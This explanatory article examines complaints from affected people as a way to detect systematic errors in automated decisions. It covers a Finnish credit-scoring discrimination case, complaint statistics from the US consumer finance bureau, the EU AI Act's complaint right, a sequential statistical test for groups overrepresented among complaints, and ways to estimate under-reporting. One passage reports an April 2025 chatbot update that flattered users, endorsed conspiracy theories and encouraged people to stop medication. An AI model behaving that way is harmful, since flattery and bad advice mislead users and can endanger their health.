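# Complaints from affected people as a way to detect errors in AI decisions

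## What a complaint channel is and what it must detect

A complaint channel lets people who think a decision about them was wrong report it to someone with the power to act. Banks, insurers and benefit offices ran such channels long before they automated any decisions. Software now refuses loans, scores job applicants and closes accounts, often without an official reviewing the individual case. Complaints provide information about the software's mistakes that does not depend on the organisation running it.

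An *affected person* is someone about whom an organisation makes an automated or AI-assisted decision, whether or not that person uses the system. A *complaint* is any report by or on behalf of an affected person that a decision or its outcome was wrong, whether it goes to the organisation, a regulator, an ombudsman or the public. An *appeal* is a complaint that asks for a review of one particular decision. A *systematic error* recurs for a kind of case or a group of people because of how the system works, unlike a one-off mistake such as a mistyped birth date. Complaints can reveal one-off mistakes, but it is much less clear how well they reveal systematic errors, especially where a decision rests on reasoning that the affected person cannot assess.

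### A refusal in Finland

In July 2015 a man in his thirties from a sparsely populated part of Finland tried to buy building materials online on credit, and the finance company Svea Ekonomi turned him down. *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, by the research and advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, describes what followed. When he asked for reasons, the company first replied that it owed him none, then that it had relied on a rating from an outside scoring service, whose statistical methods took no account of an individual applicant's creditworthiness. He went to the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, a public official who investigates unequal treatment, and the investigation took more than a year.

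The man had no payment defaults, either in the company's own records or in the credit register. Because he had no credit history, the scoring service based his score on factors such as his place of residence, sex, age and mother tongue. It gave fewer points to groups in which poor credit records were more common, so men received fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. Nobody had looked at his income. A woman or a Swedish-speaking man in his position would have got the credit.

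After conciliation failed, the ombudsman took the case to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal. The tribunal found multiple discrimination, prohibited the practice and backed the prohibition with a conditional fine of 100,000 euros. *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*, a notice from the European Data Protection Board, dates the decision to 21 March 2018, while AlgorithmWatch puts it in April. The complaint had taken more than two and a half years to produce a correction. Svea Ekonomi announced an appeal but never filed it.

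One complaint thus exposed a rule that worked against a great many people, but it did so late. Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, reports that the ombudsman considered this the first legal decision on discrimination in automated credit granting, although the procedure was not unusual. Other applicants had presumably lost points in the same way, and none of their refusals had led to a ruling.

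The man knew only that he had a clean record and that a lender had refused him. He made an *outcome complaint*, which is based on what happened to the person rather than on a fault found in the system's reasoning. He could not see that his mother tongue had counted against him. The ombudsman discovered this by examining the scoring method, and without an investigator who could do that, the complaint would have ended with the company's second letter.

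### Where complaints get lost

For a complaint to reveal a systematic error, a whole chain of things has to happen, and it can break at any link.

1. The system makes an error.
2. The affected person learns of the decision. Someone whom a system silently leaves out of an offer has nothing to object to.
3. The person sees the decision as wrong, and not as bad luck or a fair judgement.
4. The person blames the right party. In Finland the shop, the lender and the scoring service were all candidates.
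5. The person files a complaint.
6. Somebody with the power to act takes it up.
7. Somebody pools it with other complaints, or else, as the Finnish ombudsman did, examines the rule behind the decision.

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980), a paper in the sociology of law, calls the middle links naming, blaming and claiming. Naming is saying to oneself that an experience has been injurious. Blaming turns the injury into a grievance when the person attributes it to someone else's fault and believes that something might be done about it. Claiming is voicing the grievance to the party held responsible and asking for a remedy. In the paper's example, shipyard workers who installed insulation took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. Their disease, asbestosis, became a ground for compensation only when they stopped taking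 it for granted.

On their account, most cases drop out early because people do not perceive the injury, do not turn it into a grievance, or complain only to friends. They suspected that naming matters most. Automated decisions give some reason to agree, since people who accept a score as authoritative do not get as far as blaming anyone. *Understanding Contestability on the Margins* (Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2024) cites studies of vulnerable people subject to AI decisions on loans, hiring and diagnosis, who felt the system's authority and a sense of indebtedness more strongly than scepticism or a sense of injustice.

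The *reporting rate* is the share of wrongly treated people who complain. It equals the product of the shares who get through links 2 to 5, with each share taken among those who got through the link before. If half get through each link, the reporting rate is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6 per cent. A perfect complaint form that led everyone who reached link 5 to file would raise the rate only to 12.5 per cent, and all the new complainants would be people who had already noticed the error and blamed the right party. Felstiner and his co-authors had a similar worry that legal aid and small claims courts may widen the inequality they are meant to reduce, because help at the late stages goes to people who have come through the early ones.

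People who do not complain are also hard to study. To find out why some sick workers do not know that they are sick, a researcher has to ask about symptoms, and asking may change the answer. Sometimes documents can identify injured people without the need to ask them. Unfair loan contracts, for example, identify the injured house buyers whether or not the buyers have noticed. Later scholars have kept the framework but loosened its order. *The dynamic and iterative pre-dispute phases*, a review of 572 articles that apply or refer to the framework, treats it as too linear and stresses how much the institutional, political, cultural and legal setting affects which problems become disputes.

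Other people can help someone through several steps of a complaint. Karusala and her co-authors interviewed applicants, administrators, lawyers and workers from non-governmental organisations about land and housing schemes near Chennai in India and affordable housing around Boston. They found that people needed clear information about a decision to contest it, but that information was not enough. People also depended on the patient work of intermediaries, who helped them throughout the process and not just after a refusal. Neither place used algorithms, so the finding applies to automated decisions only by analogy, though there is no obvious reason why people would need less help with a computer-generated refusal.

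They also point to a gap in the research on explaining automated decisions. Much of that research aims at "algorithmic recourse", which means telling a refused applicant what to change to succeed next time, such as raising their income by a stated amount. This advice assumes that the decision was correct. It would have served the Finnish applicant badly, because advice limited to what he could feasibly change would have left out his sex and mother tongue, which made the refusal unlawful.

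### Two jobs for one complaint

A complaint can get one case corrected, and it can also reveal a systematic error. The law professor Angela Littwin distinguishes these two uses in *Why Process Complaints?* (2015), which discusses a 1974 study of the Wisconsin insurance commissioner's office by William Whitford and Spencer Kimball. Agencies process complaints to settle disputes too small to justify hiring a lawyer, and to inform their own rulemaking and enforcement. They also want good will from the public, politicians and the companies.

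A channel can correct individual decisions well and still be bad at finding systematic errors, because the two jobs need different things. To correct a decision, a reviewer needs the file and the authority to change the outcome. To find a systematic error, someone has to know how the complaints compare with all the decisions made, including those nobody complained about. Suppose a lender's system wrongly refuses 1,000 people for the same reason, 20 of them appeal, and the lender reverses all 20 refusals. The appeal process has corrected every case it received, but 980 people are still without loans, and the system will refuse the next applicant of the same kind. Quick corrections can even hide the pattern, because people stop pressing for the cause once their own cases are fixed.

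The number of successful complaints also does not measure the number of errors. In Wisconsin, insurers made voluntary adjustments in about 33 per cent of cases, but the office thought the company had been wrong in only 15 per cent. In the other 18 per cent, the company made an adjustment without having been at fault. An agency that records only the relief cannot tell which adjustments corrected errors. Littwin also cautions that complainants are not a random sample, so the problems they report may not be typical of the people the agency serves.

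### The main channels

The most direct channel is an appeal to the decider, which has the file and can reverse the decision at once. But the decider also has a motive to treat each error as isolated, and outsiders cannot see any pattern unless it publishes its figures. An ombudsman is independent of the organisation and, as in Finland, may be able to look beyond a single case, but its investigations are long and cover few cases.

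Online platforms run notice-and-action systems, in which anyone can report a post that appears illegal and the platform decides whether to remove it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires such systems, and also requires all but the smallest online platforms to let users contest the removal of a post or the suspension of an account. A platform may therefore receive opposite complaints about one decision, from the person who wanted the post removed and from the person who wrote it.

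A regulator's complaint database pools complaints about many companies, which no single company can do. The best-known example is run by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US federal agency that Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) describes how the process worked in 2025.

A consumer who complains to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau identifies the company and chooses the product and issue from set categories. The Bureau received more than 6.6 million complaints in 2025, a total it attributes in part to mass-produced submissions. It has since begun sending people who dispute an entry in their credit report to the reporting agency first. Staff and software then screen the complaints. The Bureau forwarded 90 per cent of them to companies, nearly all within a day, referred 3 per cent to other regulators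 and judged 7 per cent not actionable.

The company has 15 calendar days to reply to the consumer and the Bureau. If it needs longer, it must send an interim explanation by then and a final response within 60 days. The company chooses how to label the outcome. In 2025 companies closed fewer than 1 per cent of complaints with monetary relief, 37 per cent with non-monetary relief such as a corrected credit report, and 53 per cent with an explanation alone. Another 9 per cent received an administrative response, which a company may use when, for example, it suspects fraud or an unauthorised third party. When companies mislabel an outcome, they most often choose "explanation" for a case in which they gave relief, so the published shares somewhat understate how often complainants received relief.

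In the last step, complaints go into the public Consumer Complaint Database, except for some, such as duplicates and those that companies have returned as suspected fraud.

The Bureau does not rule on who was right at any point in this sequence. It relies mainly on what companies grant voluntarily, as Littwin observed a decade earlier, and a company was most likely to attract attention by answering late. She rated the Bureau as mixed at settling disputes and particularly strong at using complaints to guide its supervision and rulemaking, the reverse of the lender with the perfect appeal record. But she was judging a system that handled about 240,600 complaints a year.

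Even a large pool of complaints needs to be compared with the number of decisions made. The Bureau instead reports complaints per head of population by state, with Georgia highest and Vermont lowest. Georgians may have more dealings with lenders and credit bureaus, be readier to complain, or suffer more errors, and we can't tell from this figure alone which of these explains the difference.

### Article 85 of the EU AI Act

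The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, adds its own complaint channel. Article 85 lets any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act complain to the relevant market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act. The authority must take complaints into account in its surveillance work, but the article doesn't promise the complainant a ruling on the individual case, so the channel mainly serves the second job. *Article 85 Right to Lodge a Complaint with a Market Surveillance Authority*, a guide by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reproduces the article's wording.

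The right to complain under Article 85 has applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment in July 2026 postponed sections of Chapter III of the Act, but Article 85 is in Chapter IX and keeps the general start date set by Article 113. The duties for stand-alone "high-risk" systems, including those for credit assessment and employment, now start on 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Under the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, systems already on the market by then are generally exempt from those duties until their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A person whom a credit-scoring system refuses today can file a complaint under Article 85, but most of the duties the system might breach do not yet bind anyone. They can still use equality law, as the Finnish applicant did.

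Where a complaint goes depends on the system. The European Commission's AI Office supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and those inside the very largest platforms and search engines. Its complaint form requires the complainant's identity, the country of the incident and a detailed description of the alleged infringement, according to the Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* page. The office may use its investigative powers in response to a complaint, even before it opens a formal investigation. Other complaints go to national authorities. As of 17 June 2026, six member states had yet to designate any, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a reference site on the Act.

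Complainants must describe the infringement, but affected people may not know enough to do so. The Finnish applicant could have described the refusal in as much detail as the form required, but the infringement was in a scoring method he had never seen.

### Other ways to find errors

Organisations and regulators can look for errors without waiting for complaints. They can have qualified people decide a random sample of cases afresh, which also catches errors that the victims never noticed. Outside auditors can submit matched test cases that differ in one respect, such as the applicant's sex, and compare the results. These methods find the kinds of error that somebody thought to look for, whereas a complaint may concern a harm that nobody anticipated. Internal monitoring, in which the organisation that makes or runs a system tracks its performance in use, is the cheapest to maintain because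 the organisation already has the data. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a written plan for this monitoring, and the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template.

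## Theory: when complaints can reveal a systematic error

The CFPB's figures don't compare complaints with the number of decisions made. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test based on that comparison, which looks for groups that make up a larger share of complaints than of everyone subject to the decisions. The test runs continuously, so it can raise an alarm as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The paper also sets out what must be true of how people complain for an alarm to show that a group suffers more harm.

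### Overrepresentation

In this setting, a system makes decisions about a known population, such as everyone who applies to one bank for a loan. Some of its decisions do harm, such as refusing a loan to someone who could easily repay it. Some people complain, including a few whom the system treated correctly. The complaints arrive one at a time, and each contains enough information to sort the complainant into groups. The groups may overlap, so a 23-year-old woman may belong to three groups: women, people under 25, and women under 25.

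For any one group, G, the model uses these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| μ⁰ | G's share of all the people decided about |
| μ | G's share of the complaints |
| μ/μ⁰ | G's *overrepresentation* among the complaints |
| β | the overrepresentation above which the test should raise an alarm |

A group with 10 per cent of the applicants and 15 per cent of the complaints has an overrepresentation of 1.5. The test compares the hypothesis that G's overrepresentation is at most β with the hypothesis that it is higher. Whoever runs the test must know μ⁰, G's share of the applicants. A bank knows who applied but may not record the relevant attribute, such as ethnicity, and an outside body often knows neither.

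### From overrepresentation to harm

A group may be overrepresented among complaints only because its members complain more readily. The first of the model's two main results accounts for this using the *complaint-to-victim ratio*, the number of complaints divided by the number of people harmed. This ratio is ρ in the whole population and ρ_G in the group. The quantity of interest is the group's *relative risk*, RR, its rate of harm divided by the average rate.

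The derivation is short. If 10 per cent of the people file 15 per cent of the complaints, they file 1.5 times as many per head as the average, so μ/μ⁰ also equals the group's complaints per head divided by everyone's complaints per head. Complaints per head, in turn, equal the rate of harm times the complaint-to-victim ratio. Dividing the group's figure by the overall figure gives:

μ/μ⁰ = RR × (ρ_G/ρ)

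Now suppose that ρ_G is at most b times ρ, and that the test has shown the overrepresentation to be at least β. Then:

RR ≥ β/b

If no group files more than b = 1.25 times the average number of complaints per harmed person, a group with an overrepresentation of 1.75 has a relative risk of at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4, so its members suffer harm at least 40 per cent more often than average. The rest of the calculation is arithmetic, but the value of b has to come from a source other than the complaints.

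The second result gives the group's actual rate of harm, h, and needs more assumptions. Let r be the share of all people who complain. Let T be the group's reporting rate divided by r, and let F be its *false-complaint rate* (the share of its correctly treated members who complain anyway) divided by r. The group's complaints come partly from its wrongly treated members and partly from its correctly treated ones:

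μ/μ⁰ = T × h + F × (1 − h)

Solving for h gives:

h = (μ/μ⁰ − F) / (T − F)

With β in place of μ/μ⁰, the formula gives a lower bound. Dai and colleagues use the example of β = 1.5, T = 2 and F = 1, which gives a harm rate of 50 per cent, and remark that this would be extremely high in any application. But the result depends heavily on the value of T. Where few people complain, wronged people may well complain at 16 times the average rate, and with T = 16 the same overrepresentation implies a harm rate of only about 3 per cent.

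The formula works only if T is greater than F, meaning that wronged people complain more readily than others. They do not need to understand the decision to do so, since a complaint about the outcome, like the Finnish applicant's, is enough. But if people cannot tell a wrongful refusal from a justified one, T falls towards F, and the complaints end up showing only how readily each group complains.

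### A worked example

Suppose a lender uses an AI system to decide on 100,000 applications, 10 per cent of them from group G. The system wrongly refuses 4 per cent of the applicants in G and 2 per cent of the others. In both groups, 5 per cent of the wrongly refused applicants complain, as do 0.2 per cent of the rest.

| | Group G | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Wrongly refused | 400 | 1,800 |
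| Complaints from the wrongly refused | 20 | 90 |
| Complaints from the rest | 19.2 | 176.4 |
| All complaints | 39.2 | 266.4 |

G accounts for 39.2 of 305.6 complaints, or about 12.8 per cent, so its overrepresentation is 1.28. Its relative risk is higher, at 1.82 (4 per cent against an average of 2.2 per cent). The two figures differ because of false complaints, which come from the two groups almost in proportion to their size. Only one correctly treated person in 500 files a false complaint, but these complaints make up nearly two thirds of the total. Without them, G's share would be 18.2 per cent.

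If G's wronged members complain half as often, at 2.5 per cent, they file 10 complaints instead of 20, and G's share drops to 9.9 per cent. G now looks very slightly underrepresented, even though the system wrongs its members twice as often as everyone else, and nothing in the complaints distinguishes it from a group that the system treats like any other. A halved reporting rate is not an extreme assumption, given the differences that researchers have measured in other complaint systems.

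A loss of discernment weakens the signal in a similar way, even when it affects both groups equally. If only 1 per cent of wronged people in either group recognise the error and complain, G's share is 10.7 per cent. The signal is still there, but a test takes longer to find it.

### Testing while complaints arrive

An administrator who ran an ordinary significance test after every new complaint would eventually get a false alarm, because each test is another chance for one. Sequential tests guarantee that the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level α, however long the test runs. Dai and colleagues set α at 10 per cent in their experiments.

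Their simpler test counts the complaints from G and compares the count with a threshold. After t complaints, the threshold is t × βμ⁰, the largest number expected under the innocent hypothesis, plus a safety margin that grows roughly with the square root of t. The finite-sample version of the test has a wide margin, and its guarantee holds from the first complaint. The asymptotic version has a narrower margin and raises alarms sooner, but its guarantee strictly holds only for large numbers of complaints, so they did not let it stop until a minimum number had arrived.

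The other test works like a series of bets against the innocent hypothesis. It starts with a wealth of 1, and each complaint multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ(x − βμ⁰), where x is 1 if the complaint comes from G and 0 if not, and λ is the stake, which the algorithm adjusts as it learns. With μ⁰ = 0.1, β = 1 and a stake of 0.3, a complaint from G multiplies the wealth by 1.27 and any other complaint multiplies it by 0.97. If G files 10 per cent of the complaints, the average factor is 0.1 × 1.27 + 0.9 × 0.97 = 1, so the wealth does not tend to grow. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. At α = 10 per cent, the test therefore flags the group when the wealth reaches 10.

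Nobody knows in advance which group a system harms, so the administrator runs one test for every group. Running more tests makes a false alarm more likely, so the Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of groups. With 115 groups, the wealth must reach 1,150 instead of 10. Wealth grows exponentially when a group really is overrepresented, so the waiting time grows only with the logarithm of the threshold. In the vaccine data, the correction delayed the alarm only a little.

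The delay is longer when the signal is weak. In the worked example with 12.8 per cent, the betting test would need about 560 complaints on average to flag G at β = 1 if G were the only group and the algorithm used the best stake from the start. With 115 groups it would need about 1,700 complaints, which would take some 560,000 decisions, since 100,000 decisions produce only about 306 complaints. In the version where only 1 per cent of wronged people complain, the single-group test needs about 9,600 complaints, from more than four million decisions. A large national lender might make that many decisions, but a municipal benefits office never would.

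Small groups take longer to flag than large ones. Suppose β is 1.2 and two groups are both overrepresented by a factor of 1.8, but one makes up 10 per cent of the population and the other 1 per cent. The waiting time depends on the absolute gap between μ and βμ⁰, which is 6 percentage points for the large group and 0.6 for the small one. The betting test needs about eleven times as many complaints to flag the small group, and for the counting test the theoretical bound on the waiting time is a hundred times as high. Intuitively, this is because the evidence comes mainly from the group's own complaints, and a small group supplies few. Errors affecting minorities within minorities, whom a system's designers are perhaps most likely to have overlooked, therefore take the longest to detect.

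*Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) offers a way to detect a different kind of error sooner, one that affects many groups at once. The Bonferroni method uses only the strongest stream of evidence, whereas this paper combines the wealth from all streams by averaging or multiplying it. It proves that this raises the alarm much sooner when a system fails in many groups, and not much later when it fails in only a few. However, the alarm does not identify the groups in which the system fails. The proofs also assume that the auditor sees results from every group at every step, and complaints do not arrive that way. Averaging would remain valid for complaints from overlapping groups, but multiplying requires independent streams.

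### Two experiments

Dai and colleagues first tested their method on a case with a known answer. Covid-19 vaccines raised the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, among young men. Doctors noticed individual cases early in 2021, and later analyses of report databases established which group was most affected. The researchers took the myocarditis reports in the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) in the order they arrived, sorted them into 29 groups by age and sex, and compared them with official vaccination figures. They set β = 2, assuming that no group files false reports at more than twice the average rate of all reporting. Under that assumption, an alarm shows that the vaccine harms at least some members of the group, and an alarm at a higher β indicates more harm.

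Every version of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 first, after between 34 and 111 reports:

| Test | β = 2 | β = 2.5 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, asymptotic | 34 (22 February) | 49 (10 March) | 70 (30 March) |
| Counting, finite-sample | 69 (28 March) | 74 (31 March) | 111 (20 April) |
| Betting | 61 (23 March) | 69 (28 March) | 80 (5 April) |

The tests next raised an alarm for boys aged 12 to 17, after 241 to 612 reports, between 8 May and 6 June. The US had authorised the vaccine for children aged 12 to 15 only on 10 May. The reports arrived in a partly random order, so the researchers also shuffled them 100 times. By the hundredth report, the asymptotic test had raised an alarm in all 100 shuffles, the betting test in about 80 and the finite-sample test in about 20.

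This is an impressive result, but the conditions were favorable. The researchers knew to look for myocarditis, but in real time they would have needed the doctors' case reports to know that. The harm was also concentrated in one group. VAERS contains mandatory reports from health professionals and manufacturers as well as voluntary ones from patients, so detection did not depend on a young man with chest pain connecting it to his vaccination. When a borrower is refused a loan, usually no professional has to report it.

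The second experiment, on mortgages, comes closer to automated decisions, but its complaints are simulated. The journalists Emmanuel Martinez and Lauren Kirchner had found racial disparities in US loan approvals in 2019 that remained after they accounted for applicants' finances. Dai and colleagues took the applications to three large lenders, formed 115 groups by race, sex and age, and defined harm as the refusal of someone with a healthy debt-to-income ratio. No complaint records existed for these refusals, so they simulated complaints under three assumptions. In the first, the chance that a refused applicant complains rises with financial health, from 10 per cent for those with the weakest finances to 90 per cent for those with healthy finances. In the second, everyone who is refused complains. In the third, which they call unlikely, the chance falls from 90 per cent for those with the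 weakest finances to 10 per cent for those with the healthiest.

The table shows the average number of complaints the betting test processed before its first alarm, over 100 random orderings. The true relative risk of the group the test flagged is in brackets.

| β | Healthier applicants complain more | All refused applicants complain | Healthier applicants complain less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 (1.70) | 519 (1.65) | 403 (1.65) |
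| 1.4 | 1,542 (1.77) | 1,073 (1.72) | 718 (1.68) |
| 1.6 | 4,157 (1.82) | 2,714 (1.75) | 1,688 (1.71) |
| 1.8 | 16,425 (1.98) | 9,977 (1.89) | 4,629 (1.76) |

The flagged groups were worse off, even when most complaints came from people the lender had reason to refuse. When complaints were better informed, alarms came later and flagged more severely harmed groups. Raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 multiplied the waiting time by 11 to 26, so the paper's advice is to start with a low β and raise it, which is statistically valid with these tests. The asymptotic test was faster but less trustworthy. At β = 1.6, with the healthier applicants complaining less, it stopped after 271 complaints on average, and the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05. The finite-sample test never stopped within 40,000 complaints at β = 1.8 when the healthier applicants complained more.

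In all three simulations, though, a person's chance of complaining depends only on financial health. A wrongly refused Black applicant is as likely to complain as a wrongly refused white one. The experiment therefore leaves out the case that removed the signal in the worked example, where the harmed group complains less than others who suffered the same harm. The simulated complaint rates are also very high. If 5 per cent of wronged applicants complained instead of 90 per cent, a lender would need 18 times as many refusals to collect the same number of complaints from them.

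### Estimating who stays silent

Everything in the model depends on how readily different groups complain, which cannot be worked out from complaint counts alone. Twenty complaints may come from 400 wronged people of whom 5 per cent complain, or from 800 of whom 2.5 per cent do. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, prove this for city service requests, such as residents' reports of fallen trees or potholes. The number of known incidents depends on both how often incidents happen and how likely people are to report them, so different combinations of the two can produce the same total.

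They solve this by counting duplicate reports. The first report establishes that a fallen tree exists, so the rate of further reports before the city inspects it shows how quickly people report an existing tree. If ten trees went uninspected for a combined 50 days after their first reports and drew ten more reports in that time, the rate is one report per tree every five days, and the model estimates that the average delay before a first report is also five days. The calculation leaves out trees that nobody reported.

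They applied this to 223,416 requests about street trees in New York and more than 900,000 requests in Chicago. Some neighbourhoods reported problems three times as fast as others, after allowing for the type and seriousness of the problem. In New York, a typical hazardous tree went unreported for an estimated 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens, and reporting was faster where residents were richer, whiter and more likely to have degrees. They checked their predictions using a tropical storm in August 2020 that felled many trees at a known time. When they grouped trees by predicted delay, the correlation between predicted and actual delays was 0.88, but for individual trees it was only 0.20.

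This method suits potholes much better than loan refusals. Liu and colleagues say that it works for public problems, which several people come across independently, but not easily for private ones such as bed bugs in a flat. A loan refusal is also private, since only the applicant experiences it. Many applicants run into the same faulty rule separately, but applying the method to the rule would require knowing which complaints it caused, and that is what the complaints were supposed to reveal.

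Other methods replace the duplicates with some other source of information:

- **Neighbouring cases.** Agostini, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing*, use the fact that floods spread. If a district reports no flooding after a storm but all the districts around it do, it probably flooded too. Tested on New York after Hurricane Ida, their model predicted later reports better than rival models did. It assumes that nobody reports a flood that did not happen, which would be a bold assumption about loan complaints. An equivalent for automated decisions would rest on the system treating similar files alike.
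- **Independent inspections.** Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks*, combined 9.6 million New York reports with about a million inspection results, leaving out inspections that a report had triggered. On the real data, predictions from both sources correlated with the inspectors' ratings 5.3 times as strongly as predictions from reports alone.
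- **Overlapping channels.** Suppose a lender's files contain 200 wrongly refused people and an ombudsman's files contain 100, with 20 people in both. The lender has a fifth of the ombudsman's cases, and if it also has a fifth of all cases, there are 1,000. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) develops this idea, known as capture-recapture, for deaths at sea, finds that graver incidents are more likely to be reported, and warns that the channels may not be independent. With loans they clearly would not be. People often go to the ombudsman because the lender has rejected their complaint, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimate too low.
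- **Patterns over time.** *Modelling Under-Reported Data* (2025) shows that under-reporting can leave traces in the statistical pattern of epidemic counts, from which analysts can sometimes estimate it. This exploits the way infections cause further infections, and wrongful refusals do not multiply like that.

Inspections transfer best to AI decisions. A lender could re-decide a random sample of applications to learn how often the system errs in each group. It could then estimate b, instead of guessing it, by checking which of the wrongly refused applicants had complained. The sample has to be random, because reviewing only the cases that drew complaints would reveal nothing about people who didn't complain. *Multi-Task Anti-Causal Learning for Reconstructing Urban Events from Residents' Reports* (2026) similarly warns that models of city data that treat reports as the truth can produce distorted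 estimates, especially when they compare richer and poorer areas.

This weakens the case for complaints somewhat, since a lender with a good random sample already knows its error rates. But a sample of a few hundred files will contain few members of any small group and few cases of any rare error, while complaints come from the whole population. A lender can use a modest sample to calibrate a large stream of complaints, then use the complaints to monitor errors between samples at little cost.

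### Errors that strike everyone equally

If a fault raises the rate of wrongful refusals from 2 to 4 per cent in every group, no group's relative risk changes, and neither does any group's share of the complaints. A test for overrepresentation therefore cannot detect the fault, however many complaints arrive. With the rates from the worked example, total complaints would rise from 296 to 392 per 100,000 decisions, and that rise is some evidence of a fault. But if the error has been there since the system's launch, there is no earlier, lower volume to compare with.

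Even then, the total number of complaints is in principle enough to estimate how many applicants the system wrongs, if one knows how readily people complain. Consider a system that receives 296 complaints per 100,000 decisions. If 5 per cent of wronged applicants complain and 0.2 per cent of correctly treated applicants do, the system wrongs 2 per cent of applicants. If 0.25 per cent of correctly treated applicants complain, the same total implies that it wrongs only about 1 per cent. An administrator would hardly ever know the rate of false complaints that precisely.

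Changes over time are easier to work with, if one can separate a rise in errors from a rise in attention. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes a way to do this for published AI incidents. The crowdsourced AI Incident Database held 1,200 of these in October 2025. The model divides incident counts by estimates of how much people use the systems, corrects for the delay between an event and its report, and uses Google search trends to distinguish a growing risk from a burst of publicity. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), by Jessica Dai and four co-authors, similarly tracks themes in a Reddit forum and compares them with the dates of model releases. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or companionship appeared to increase substantially after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, and an observer could have noticed this almost immediately. But without usage data,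 nobody can tell from the posts how common such use was or whether the release caused the rise.

Complaints exposed one well-known error of this kind. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users began posting examples of it flattering them, endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) points out that the fault seemed to affect all kinds of users and led to funny or alarming posts, so likes and reposts in effect added up the complaints. A wrongly weighted variable in a credit score would produce no such posts. ChatGPT users could also tell what was wrong because they saw the faulty output themselves.

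Another option is to define the groups differently. The test works with any characteristic that the administrator can look up for the whole population, and Dai and colleagues give the example of a medicine's batch. For software, it could be the version that made the decision, the office that supplied the data or the type of document the applicant uploaded. A fault that affects men and women, old and young alike may still be concentrated in one version's decisions, as long as another version was also in use.

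The content of complaints can also reveal systematic errors. In a hospital that uses AI to write up doctors' consultations, Dai and other colleagues clustered clinicians' free-text comments by topic to find recurrent types of mistake, without comparing groups of patients. The clinicians could recognise errors in the notes because they had been at the consultations. A refused applicant who has never seen the file can report only the refusal, so such complaints will look alike however many there are.

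## Complaint records checked against known victims: who complains and who stays silent

Complaint counts alone cannot show whether a group suffers more harm or is just more likely to complain. Regulators could tell the difference from a list of victims compiled without relying on complaints, but they seldom have one.

Fraudulent companies keep customer databases, which can show who their victims were. In *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (2018), Devesh Raval, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), compared the customer lists of nine companies that had faced US enforcement cases with the complaints people had made about those companies. The complaints came from the Consumer Sentinel database of the FTC, which is a consumer protection agency. Sentinel pools complaints made to the FTC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, other public agencies and the Better Business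 Bureaus, private non-profits that take complaints about businesses.

### Nine frauds with customer lists

Raval used only finished cases with at least 150 complaints and counted every customer on the lists as a victim. Raval therefore had few false complaints to allow for, and the ratio of complaints to victims is close to a reporting rate.

| Company | Type of case | Victims | Average loss | Complaints per 1,000 victims |
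|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case B (name withheld) | undisclosed | 12,311,307 | $40–90 | 0.35 |
| Ideal | payday loan applications | 2,010,169 | $30–40 | 0.70 |
| SimplePure | dietary supplements | 681,124 | $90 | 0.95 |
| WinFixer | computer security | 304,493 | $60 | 3.5 |
| Platinum | payday loan applications | 69,576 | $110 | 7.3 |
| AdvStrategy | business opportunity | 11,361 | $2,200 | 28.3 |
| Guidance | business coaching | 6,696 | $1,600–8,000 | 28.8 |
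| PHLG | money transfers to impostors | 2,641 | $500 | 109.4 |
| MoneyNow | business opportunity | 1,801 | $2,800 | 143.8 |

The nine companies had about 15.4 million victims, who accounted for just under 9,000 complaints. Complaints ranged from 0.35 to 7.3 per 1,000 victims where people lost between $30 and $110, and from about 28 to 144 where they lost $500 or more. Still, at least 85 per cent of the people who lost thousands of dollars to MoneyNow never complained to any organisation that contributes to the database.

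The size of the loss does not fully explain how often victims complain. AdvStrategy and MoneyNow both sold business opportunities and cost their victims similar sums, yet MoneyNow's victims complained five times as often. The PHLG figure is hard to compare with the others because about 90 per cent of PHLG complaints went to Western Union and MoneyGram, which had carried the payments.

SimplePure drew 650 complaints, about 2.5 times MoneyNow's 259, but it had 378 times as many victims. An agency that ranked companies by number of complaints would have badly underestimated this difference.

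Raval matched the addresses of victims, taken from customer lists, and of complainants to census data for 28,604 zip codes. One company, Ideal, bought people's payday loan applications and charged the applicants without providing any service. In that case, majority-Black areas had 2.6 times as many victims per head as the national average but only 1.8 times as many complaints. Someone with only the complaints would have seen that these areas were harmed more than others but underestimated the difference. In the similar Platinum case, majority-Black areas had nearly 2.9 times as many victims and 1.4 times as many complaints.

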